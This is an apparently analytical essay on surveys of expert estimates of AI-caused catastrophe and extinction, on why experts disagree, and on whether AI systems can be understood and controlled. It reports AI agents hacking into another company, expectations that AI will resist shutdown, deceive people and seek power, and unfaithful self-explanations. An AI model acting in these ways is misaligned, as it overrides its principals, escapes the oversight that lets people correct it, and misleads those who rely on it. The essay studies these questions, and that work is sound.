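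In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading conferences much the same question. Their median probability was 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome and 20% for an "extremely good" one. ESPAI's median for the worst band was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, and its 2022 sample came from the same two conferences. It isn't clear why the 2019 figure was lower.

Two other surveys measured opinion without asking for probabilities. In one, a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists by Michael and colleagues, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that it was plausible for decisions by AI to cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues, who review both surveys, count the result as broadly in line with their own. That is reasonable, but "plausible" is loose enough that someone who thinks the chance is 1% could agree with the statement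 while someone who thinks it is 5% rejects it.

In 2023, the polling company Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". About 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic, 15% were somewhat pessimistic and 2% were extremely pessimistic. People can be optimistic overall and still fear a disaster, so the 2% doesn't measure how many professors fear one. In ESPAI, nearly half of the optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad effect.

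### Experts and superforecasters in the tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament separated extinction from smaller disasters and from disempowerment, so its figures are easier to interpret. This table shows median forecasts for outcomes caused by AI by 2100.

| Group | A tenth of humanity killed | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |

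Experts on nuclear and biological risks gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction. A group of only 15 specialists in existential risk in general gave it a 4.75% chance.

The AI experts thought AI was about eight times as likely to cause human extinction as the superforecasters did, and about six times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity. Both groups thought most AI disasters of that size would stop short of extinction. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median forecast for such a disaster gives a rough estimate of the chance that it would go on to kill everyone, about one in four for the AI experts and slightly less than one in five for the superforecasters.

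The superforecasters' median describes the group's view fairly precisely, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. The interval for the AI experts' median is 0.49% to 10%, so a second group of similar experts could easily have had a median of 1% or 8%.

The fairest comparison between two surveys is between the AI experts' forecast in the tournament and the answers to ESPAI's 100-year question, because they cover similar periods (78 and 100 years) and both groups know AI. ESPAI's 5% is higher than the tournament's 3%, as expected, because only ESPAI's figure includes disempowerment. The interval around the 3% is wide, so the two results are compatible.

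### What the Delphi study found

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study in which experts divided their probability for each of 24 risks among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In the "business as usual" scenario, the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Nearly all of the experts (269 of 272) had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so they may be more worried than other AI researchers.

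The five risks with the most severe expected harm were:

- dangerous capabilities, meaning that AI becomes able to do such things as deceive people, develop weapons or copy itself
- competitive dynamics, or the race between developers and between countries
- weapons and cyberattacks
- the centralization of power
- false information

In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, the probability stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. It fell to 10% or below for competitive dynamics and false information, so the experts apparently think ordinary measures would do more about those two. One expert wrote that power centralization was hard to reverse by technical means because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it.

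These figures are less startling given how broadly the initiative defines "catastrophic." An outcome counts if it causes a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in damage, or what the initiative calls civilization-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. Hurricane Katrina did more than 100 billion dollars of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down payment systems in several large countries might cross the financial threshold without killing anyone.

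The range of qualifying harms also explains why inequality and unemployment can rank beside weapons. Very few experts can have expected lost jobs to kill a million people by 2030, but the financial threshold of 100 billion dollars is less than half a percent of annual US economic output. The study doesn't break each figure down into deaths, financial losses and intangible harm, so the figures don't give the chance that AI will kill a million people. For some of the 18 risks, that chance would probably be far lower than 10%.

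The initiative argues that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That is easy to accept if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less obvious if it is a financial loss as large as one a single storm has caused. Governments tolerate a substantial chance of another such storm every few years.

### Why it isn't one overall 10 percent

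NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) reports that the study found a 10% chance that AI systems will cause catastrophic harm in the next five years, meaning more than a million deaths or over 100 billion dollars in losses. This is wrong because it leaves out the intangible harms, which makes the catastrophe sound more physical than it has to be, and, more importantly, because it presents 18 separate judgements as one.

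The experts judged each risk separately. The chance that at least one of the 18 leads to a catastrophe can't be lower than the highest chance for any single risk, so it is at least 10%. It could be much higher. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and the risks were independent, the chance that none led to a catastrophe would be 0.9 to the 18th power, or 15%, and the chance that at least one did would be 85%.

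The 85% would be a bad estimate too, because the risks overlap heavily. For example, a company might release a model too early because a rival is about to release one, and criminals might then use it to attack a power grid. An expert could count that single disaster under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Multiplying as though these were three separate dangers would exaggerate the total.

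The group's overall probability must therefore lie somewhere between that of the highest single risk and near-certainty, and the range can't be narrowed using the published averages. Different experts rated different risks, so Saeri and colleagues would have had to ask the whole group for one overall probability. For now, an accurate summary is that AI-risk specialists gave each of 18 risks an average chance of at least 10% of causing very large harm, broadly defined, by 2030.

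### The estimates side by side

The table collects the main results. Most figures are medians, and the exceptions say so.

| Outcome | Period | Group | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm from one given risk (over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or comparable intangible harm) | 2025–2030, business as usual | Delphi experts | Mean of 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | Tournament, superforecasters | 2.13% |
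| AI kills a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | Tournament, AI experts | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Tournament, superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Tournament, AI experts | 3% |
| Extinction or comparable disempowerment | Within 100 years | ESPAI 2023 | 5% |
| Extinction or comparable disempowerment | No limit | ESPAI 2022 and 2023 | 5% |
| Extinction or comparable disempowerment, through inability to control AI | No limit | ESPAI 2022 and 2023 | 10% |
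| Extinction or comparable disempowerment | No limit, or 100 years for some respondents | ESPAI 2024 | 10% |
| Extremely bad long-run effect, if HLMI exists | No limit | ESPAI 2016, 2022 and 2023 | 5% |
| Extremely bad long-run effect, if HLMI exists | No limit | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2% |
| Extremely bad long-run effect, if HLMI exists | No limit | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Mean of 18% |

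Some well-known individuals have chosen to give their own estimates, which are not survey data. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that one chance in ten of human extinction from AI in the next ten years "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. NDTV omits that remark and reports him as saying that the chance is 10%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view, not the company's, and that he rates the risk from today's models as low. The L.A. Times shortens his period to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. Others give no number. Nate Soares calls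 extinction the most likely outcome in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term. Hubinger's estimate is a much stronger claim than the similar ESPAI median for 2024, because it covers only extinction, and only within ten years. To be consistent, he would have to give ESPAI's broader question an answer at least as high, and probably a good deal higher.

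## Why experts disagree, and what their probabilities are worth

Individual experts give very different figures for the chance that AI will destroy humanity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0% from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

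Experts' probabilities differ partly because people are estimating different things. "P(doom)" is a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization. In 2023, Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of someone building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would by then have irreversibly damaged its future in some way. Either number could be called his p(doom). Estimates also differ in their time limits and assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about one half had no time limit, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

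ESPAI put the same wording to hundreds of people, and their answers were still far apart, so much of the disagreement is real. This complicates the argument that people usually make from the surveys, which goes roughly like this:

1. The respondents know AI.
2. Knowing AI helps them judge how likely a catastrophe is.
3. The numbers they give are what they believe.
4. The median sums up what the group believes.
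5. Governments should therefore treat the risk as real.

Critics have objected to every step, but some of their objections would leave the conclusion standing even if they succeeded.

### What AI researchers know

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes Yampolskiy's objection that AI researchers specialize in areas such as computer vision, which doesn't make them experts on AI safety, just as writing software doesn't make someone an expert on cybersecurity. Field's survey of 111 AI experts supports the objection. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on this idea.

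Still, even a vision researcher who hasn't read the safety literature knows from daily work how often trained models do things their designers didn't intend, and that is relevant to the risk. Removing the respondents who know least about the subject wouldn't lower ESPAI's figures, since those who had thought more about it gave a somewhat higher median. So the objection is a reason to distrust the precise figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is too high.

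### A probability with nothing to calculate it from

An insurer can estimate the chance that a 20-year-old driver will crash this year from how often such drivers crashed in the past. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit and the laws of motion to estimate the chance that it will hit the Earth, even though it has never hit anything before. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* that neither method works for extinction caused by AI, because there are no similar past cases to count (a "reference class") and no theory from which to calculate the probability. In their view, the estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and stating them as numbers makes them look more reliable than they are.

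*The AI Risk Spectrum*, which takes the danger seriously, agrees that there is no standard method for estimating the risk. Each estimate depends on one person's views about when powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to align, how well governments will cope and what could go wrong.

One response is to break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. *The Economics of p(doom)* does this with four probabilities, but its rough scenarios reproduce totals that experts had already given, so the estimates for the steps are not evidence for those totals.

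Reasonable people can hold moderate views about each step toward a catastrophe and still disagree widely about its overall probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires that someone builds AI much more capable than people, that it pursues goals nobody intended, that nobody notices in time, and that nobody can then stop it. A researcher who gives each step a 32% chance, assuming the steps before it have happened, gets a total of about 1%. One who gives each step 71% gets about 25%. These totals match the lower and upper quartiles of ESPAI's 2024 answers.

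Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in 2026 that claims of this kind can't be falsified. No single outcome can refute a probability between 0 and 100%. We can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on the hundreds of days when they gave a 10% chance of rain, but we can't do that with extinction.

We can sometimes test the reasoning behind an estimate. If someone's estimate of 20% depends on AI systems learning to resist shutdown, years of experiments in which increasingly capable systems never do so should lower it. This works less well for someone who expects AI to behave safely until it is too powerful to stop, because their theory also predicts good behaviour. Unless people who hold that view name some other observation that would count against it, Khlaaf's objection applies to them in full.

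In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace gives one reason to listen to researchers' guesses anyway. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would be very reassuring if true, but the survey shows it is false. This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on the forecasts being accurate, only on what researchers think, which surveys can measure.

Her other reason is that policy always depends on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She accepts that the forecasts are rough and recommends more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that governments don't always need a probability, because they can choose measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones, and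 better defences against cyberattacks might be an example. But a government considering a long pause in AI development, for example, has to form some view of how dangerous continuing would be, even if nobody writes it down.

### What people mean by 5 percent

Respondents may also form these probabilities only when someone asks for them. Grace and her colleagues describe an experiment reported by Karger and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute in their report on the 2022 tournament. College graduates estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in different formats. In one format, they first read the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". These answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

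A plausible explanation is that people asked for a percentage tend to think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and there is no whole number between 0 and 1. Someone who merely feels that extinction is very unlikely may write 1 or 5 without considering one in a million.

Grace thinks this can't explain ESPAI's medians. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would choose 5. She admits that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for much smaller chances, but replacing them all with one in a billion wouldn't change the median. Many respondents also gave answers of 10%, 50% or more, which can't all be clumsy attempts to enter a tiny number. If comparing AI risk with other unlikely events made people's estimates much lower, people who have thought a lot about AI risk should give much lower estimates than others,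 because they will have come across such comparisons, but their estimates are similar or higher.

The point about whole numbers holds only if respondents have a small number in mind and round it. The experiment suggests that many people have no number in mind and make one up from hints in the question. Someone who has only the word "unlikely" to go on could write 5 as easily as 1. The point about people who have thought a lot about the risk is also weak, because worry may have led them to think about it.

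Grace's best reply is that a much lower answer isn't necessarily a better one. The lightning example is also a hint about how large the answer should be, and examples such as the chance of dying of heart disease or of a coup in an unstable country might have raised the answers instead. So the experiment shows that estimates depend heavily on the format, at least among college graduates, but not which format is more accurate. Grace knows of only one experiment that has found the effect. AI Impacts could check whether it applies to AI researchers by giving the lightning version to a random half of its respondents.

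Researchers' probabilities can also be compared with how much they worry. Portfolio reports that only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This appears to be the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which Grace criticizes for its 4% response rate. Portfolio rightly adds that people can take an extreme risk seriously and still think of other problems first. ESPAI's 2024 round asked about both probability and concern. In it, 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or comparable disempowerment, and 46% thought powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. Those shares are close, which suggests that the probabilities aren't just noise. However, 83% thought false information deserved that much concern, so it is unsurprising that few researchers in the other survey named existential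 risk first.

### One cause that seems likelier than all causes

ESPAI's 2023 medians were 5% on the general extinction question and 10% on the control question, which covers only part of the same danger. No single person could coherently give both answers, because the general question also includes other AI catastrophes, such as one caused by people using AI to engineer a virus, so its answer should be at least as high.

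Bets make the mistake easier to see. Suppose Anna thinks $10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if we lose control of AI and go extinct, and $5 is fair for a ticket that pays $100 if AI drives us extinct in any way. Ben sells her the first ticket and buys the second from her, which puts him $5 ahead. If we lose control and go extinct, both tickets pay $100 and cancel out. If AI drives us extinct in some other way, only Ben's ticket pays. If AI doesn't drive us extinct, neither pays. Anna loses at least $5 in every case, assuming the bets could be settled after extinction.

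Unlike Anna, each respondent in the survey answered only one version of the question. Suppose five people answer the general question with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30%, and five others answer the control question with 1, 2, 10, 10 and 30%. All ten people may be coherent, yet the medians are 5% and 10%, because one person's choice between two round numbers is enough to double the median.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the real gap, though. The means, which depend less on round numbers, were 16.2% for the general question and 19.4% for the control question. Given how widely the answers varied, two random groups with the same opinions would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The control question also had the higher mean in 2022, but the groups were too small then for the difference to mean much.

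As suggested earlier, a better explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) found the same error among professional forecasters. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, though its event could happen only if the first group's event did.

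Grace and colleagues regard effects like this as evidence that even the group's combined answer isn't an accurate guide to the truth. But specifying a cause raised the mean by about a fifth, which is small compared with the difference between researchers who say 1% and those who say 25%. In 2024, the median for the general question was 10%, the same as the control question's median in earlier years. The gap may have closed, but Portfolio doesn't give a separate figure for the control question in that round.

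### A field without a consensus

Hanania objects to using any summary figure. He writes that non-experts can usually trust an expert consensus, but that the field can't agree on anything when a quarter of the researchers say 1% or less and another quarter say 25% or more. He also mentions a chart of estimates from 2022 in which the probabilities experts give for extinction by 2100 range from 0.1% to 100%, spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

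If the right answer were 10%, a quarter of ESPAI's respondents would be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Grace concedes in the FAQ that, with answers this varied, individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, but says we can infer nothing from this about the group's combined judgment. The average of many poor guesses can be very good when people make different mistakes that cancel out, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. But AI researchers read many of the same arguments and react to the same news, so they may share mistakes, and asking more of them wouldn't correct those.

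The median also depends on who is asked. On similar questions, it was 2% among the researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 and about 50% among the self-selected Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. A claim like "experts think the risk is 10%" omits which group was surveyed and when.

Respondents disagree about the number, but at least three quarters of them in 2024 put the chance at 1% or more. Grace and colleagues conclude from the wide spread in 2023 that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that such an outcome is either certain or implausible. The data support this modest claim. The argument can survive without a consensus because step 5 needs only a risk that researchers can't dismiss. But being unable to dismiss a risk is different from having evidence for it, and someone who thinks most of the respondents have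 never examined the question will give little weight to their leaving it open.

### Whether 2 and 17 percent call for the same response

A commenter on Hanania's article argues that the disagreement hardly matters for policy, because a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar responses. In either case, the commenter writes, we should try to bring the chance down by a few orders of magnitude. This is an argument about expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 160 million lives, about twice the number who died in the Second World War, and a 17% chance is an expected loss of 1.36 billion.

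Whether both numbers justify the same action depends on how expensive and how harmful the action is. The table compares two hypothetical measures. The first is a research programme that removes a twentieth of the risk and costs as much as a million lives would be worth. The second is a long pause that halves the risk but delays medical advances that would have saved 200 million people.

| If the chance of extinction is | Expected lives saved by the research (cost: 1 million) | Expected lives saved by the pause (cost: 200 million) |
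|---|---|---|
| 17% | 68 million | 680 million |
| 2% | 8 million | 80 million |
| 0.38% (the tournament's superforecasters) | 1.5 million | 15 million |
| 1 in 20 million | 20 | 200 |

The research is worthwhile at 17%, 2% and even the superforecasters' figure, so the commenter is right about cheap measures. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise argues that even unlikely catastrophes justify large investments in safety research. But the pause is worthwhile only at 17%, so the disagreement between experts does matter for expensive measures.

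The last row shows that the argument also depends on what people mean by 5%. It holds if their answers are ten times too high, but not if they are a million times too high. Counting all the future people who will never live if humanity goes extinct could rescue the argument, because the expected loss might then be enormous even at 1 in 20 million. But then almost any story about extinction, however far-fetched, would justify almost any expense, and most people would take that as a sign the reasoning has gone wrong.

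The share of the risk that a measure would remove is also a guess, and it has been surveyed less often than the risk itself. A pause in one country might even increase the risk by leaving the lead to less careful developers elsewhere. In that case, a higher probability of catastrophe would be a stronger reason not to pause.

The commenter doubts that we would lose much by pausing, arguing that AI capable of curing all diseases would also be capable of killing us, and that in most futures without extinction, AI never becomes that capable. In 2023, however, 68% of ESPAI's respondents thought good effects more likely than bad ones, even assuming that human-level machines will exist.

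Another comment on the article describes the opposite mistake, which is to treat optimistic forecasts as a reason against regulation. The forecasters may be optimistic because they expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance of strict regulation, under which the risk is 0.5%, and a 20% chance of none, under which it is 8%. Their overall estimate is 2%, but the risk without regulation is four times as high. ESPAI's general question doesn't specify which policies to assume, so the answers probably combine the risks with and without strict regulation.

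### Tools or agents

Field ran a survey to try to explain why the estimates differ. He emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, most of them NeurIPS authors, and about 10% replied. He ran the study during ERA:AI, a research fellowship in Cambridge that also funded it, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from that fellowship.

Field used the language model Claude to extract reasons for doubting AI risk from transcripts of 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts. He turned the nine most common themes into statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 5. They also rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. Although the paper's title mentions p(doom), the nine statements measure agreement,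 so the survey can't link particular beliefs to particular probabilities.

The answers formed two clusters. People who thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view, and people who held it tended to want AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view thought that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

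"Two worldviews" may be too strong, because the answers would also be correlated if respondents were spread evenly between the two views. Many respondents held mixed opinions. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

The differences between professions are more informative:

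| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups almost agree on whether advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves. They disagree much more about whether people could stop such an AI and whether today's methods will lead to AGI. These differences fit the four-step example, in which small disagreements about each step add up to a large disagreement about the total.

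Every average in the column for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so the column probably comes from seven people. Most of them had been in the same fellowship, and they can't represent safety researchers in general.

### Whether sceptics are uninformed

Field's most quoted result is about familiarity with safety concepts. Only 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly says that only 21% "had heard of" it. The 21% excludes people who had heard only the name.) The figure was 23% for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

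He suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. His evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks is 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The 15% who thought we can always turn off the AI must be three or four people. People who already fear AI also have more reason to read the safety literature, so concern may lead to familiarity as much as the reverse.

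The questions also test vocabulary, and people can have an idea without knowing what safety researchers call it. Although 63% of Field's respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, which is the best-known example of it. Some sceptics held views that more reading might not change. One respondent wrote that neural networks can never produce AGI. Others thought the real danger is unethical companies, or slow damage to society through false information and inequality. These sceptics may understand safety researchers' argument quite well but disagree about what AI will become or which harms matter.

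Field also tested whether arguments change minds. Respondents rated the nine statements twice, and in between, each read one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Russell's text was the most popular, but none of the four changed opinions by more than chance could explain.

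If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, we'd expect the three texts about the dangers of technology to change readers' views more than the magazine article did. But the test was weak, because the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past them. That is about 22 per text, too few to detect a small change.

### Sceptics and worriers who worked together

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a much more thorough attempt to change minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. The "concerned" participants were all experts in AI or its risks, and the "sceptical" ones were mainly superforecasters. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would settle it. The participants had far more time than Field's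 respondents, and each side learned the other's arguments.

The participants' estimates hardly changed. The median concerned participant's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptic's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups' final median estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

The institute tested several explanations for the disagreement. The participants had engaged with the opposing arguments and understood them, so misunderstanding wasn't the cause. The two groups also had similar expectations of what AI will be able to do. Both gave a probability of around 90% that by 2100 AI will cheaply outperform people at more than 95% of economically valuable tasks. Contrary to what many people assume about sceptics, these sceptics expected extremely capable AI and still thought it would almost certainly not wipe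 out humanity this century. The institute found some support for explanations based on longer-term expectations and on general outlook, such as how much weight to give to humanity having survived every previous change.

The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants 40%, that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So much of their disagreement was about how soon things could go badly wrong and how bad they would get. ESPAI's general question has no time limit, so two respondents could give the same answer while disagreeing completely about this century.

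The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates, and considered only those that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation will find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Both sides agreed in advance that the result of this test should affect their views, which partly answers Khlaaf.

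But the institute expected the answer to close the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. A crux can't close more of a gap unless its answer is both surprising and decisive, because a person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would have after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. For example, if a concerned participant at 20% thinks a "yes" has a 40% chance and would go up to 26% after it, they must go down to 16% after a "no", because 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16 = 20. A sceptic at 0.12% who thinks a "yes" has a 10% chance could multiply their estimate by five after a "yes" and still be at only 0.6%.

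According to the L.A. Times, a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. Gaining access to other people's computers is one way to acquire resources, but the crux also requires an AI to be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Judging by their own answers, the sceptics would become more worried if an evaluator found all three abilities before 2030, but would still consider extinction this century very unlikely.

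## Whether experts think AI systems are understood and controllable

Shutting down an AI that resists is a control problem, and it would be harder if nobody knew why the AI was resisting. Surveys contain far fewer questions about understanding and control than about AI timelines and disasters. "Understand" and "control" also each cover several abilities, and a system's developers can have some of them without the others.

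### Four ways to understand a system

Suppose a bank trains a neural network to approve or refuse loans. The network contains millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which an automatic procedure changes little by little until the network's decisions match those in past cases. The bank's engineers might understand it in any of these ways:

- They know its construction. They wrote the code, they kept all the past cases, and they can print out every parameter.
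- They can predict its behaviour on applications it hasn't seen, including odd ones.
- They can explain one output, such as why it refused a customer named Maria.
- They can explain its mechanism, meaning what the parameters compute together, as a locksmith can explain what each part of a lock does.

The engineers can know exactly how the network was built and still have none of the other abilities. The training procedure, not a person, set the parameters, and the engineers can't learn anything about Maria from a printout of several million numbers. They can run the network on her application and see that it refuses her, but they have only observed its behaviour, without predicting or explaining it.

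Suppose the network also writes a reason for each decision, and for Maria it writes "income too low". An engineer doubles the income on Maria's form and runs it again, and the network still refuses. With a different postcode, it approves. So the written reason was false and the postcode is part of the true one, but the engineer still doesn't know how the network uses postcodes or what else it would do with them.

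People can also predict a system's behavior without being able to explain it. After trying the network on 100,000 old applications, the bank may know quite accurately what share of next month's applications the network will refuse. Medicine has often worked this way. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

Developers of large language models are in a similar position to the bank's engineers, but their systems are much larger and people can type anything into them. This makes the systems' behavior harder to predict, because no set of past cases covers everything users might ask.

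### Two kinds of control

Controlling today's systems means stopping them, correcting them and confining them to the computers, data and money they are supposed to use. The bank can do much of this without knowing how the network works. It can withdraw the network, retrain it without postcodes and give it no access to customers' accounts. Retraining is the least certain to work, because the network might still infer roughly where people live from the branch they use, and the engineers would find out only if they thought to test for it.

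AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, are harder to confine than a loan network because they need some access to the outside world to be useful. Whatever the reason, confinement failed when the OpenAI agents hacked into another company, which their developers presumably never meant them to do.

Controlling a system more capable than its overseers is a different problem, because they may not know when to intervene. A beginner supervising a chess grandmaster can stop the game at any time, but can't tell whether a strange move is a blunder or the start of a win. This already happens in narrow fields. The L.A. Times notes that people are using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and presumably only a few specialists can check the answers. Control would be harder if a system surpassed its overseers in most fields, pursued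 goals they didn't share and could foresee what would make them suspicious.

### Whether AI will explain its choices

AI Impacts added the most direct survey question on understanding to ESPAI in 2023. It asked respondents whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able "to know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". AI Impacts defined "true reasons" as the AI's correct explanation of its internal decision-making, in a form that people can understand, even if the decision itself was wrong. The question received 912 answers, according to the preprint by Grace and colleagues.

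| Answer | Probability it stands for | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 5% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The journal version gives the range for "even odds" as 20%, which looks like a misprint.)

About three in five respondents put the probability that users in 2028 would be able to know an AI system's reasons below 50%. If we take the middle of each answer's range, the average probability is about 36%.

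The question was about the future, but the answers also suggest what researchers thought of the systems of 2023. Anyone who believed that users could already learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices would probably have expected the same in 2028, unless they thought AI would become harder to explain. So probably no more than about a fifth of respondents thought users could already do this.

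It is less clear which kind of understanding they had in mind. The explanation has to come from the AI and be about one particular choice, like Maria's refusal, but it also has to describe the internal process correctly, which requires some knowledge of the mechanism. A researcher might expect that by 2028 specialists will be able to examine a model's internals and find its reasons, while ordinary users will still get a plausible story from the model. That researcher would have no obvious answer to the question as worded.

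The respondents also answered before companies introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps. Like the explanation "income too low", these steps are more output from the same network, and nothing in the way they are produced guarantees that they match what led to the answer, even if a user who reads them feels that the question is settled. I'd guess that some respondents would be more optimistic now and some less. We can check their answers when the 2028 systems arrive.

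### Surprise, deception and power

In the same round, between 649 and 667 people judged how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The results published for six of them bear on understanding or control:

| Trait of at least some leading systems in 2043 | Result |
|---|---|
| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% said likely or very likely |
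| Talk like a human expert on most topics | 81.4% said likely or very likely |
| Frequently behave in ways that surprise people | 69.1% said likely or very likely |
| Sometimes deceive people to achieve a goal, without anyone intending it | Median of even chance or higher |
| Can be trusted to explain their actions accurately | Median of even chance |
| Take actions to attain power | Median below even chance |

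Power-seeking was the only one of the eleven traits whose median rating was below "even chance". Grace and colleagues call it arguably the most sinister trait because a well-known argument for extinction-level danger depends on it. Respondents reached no consensus on it or on most of the other traits, and no more than 55% chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

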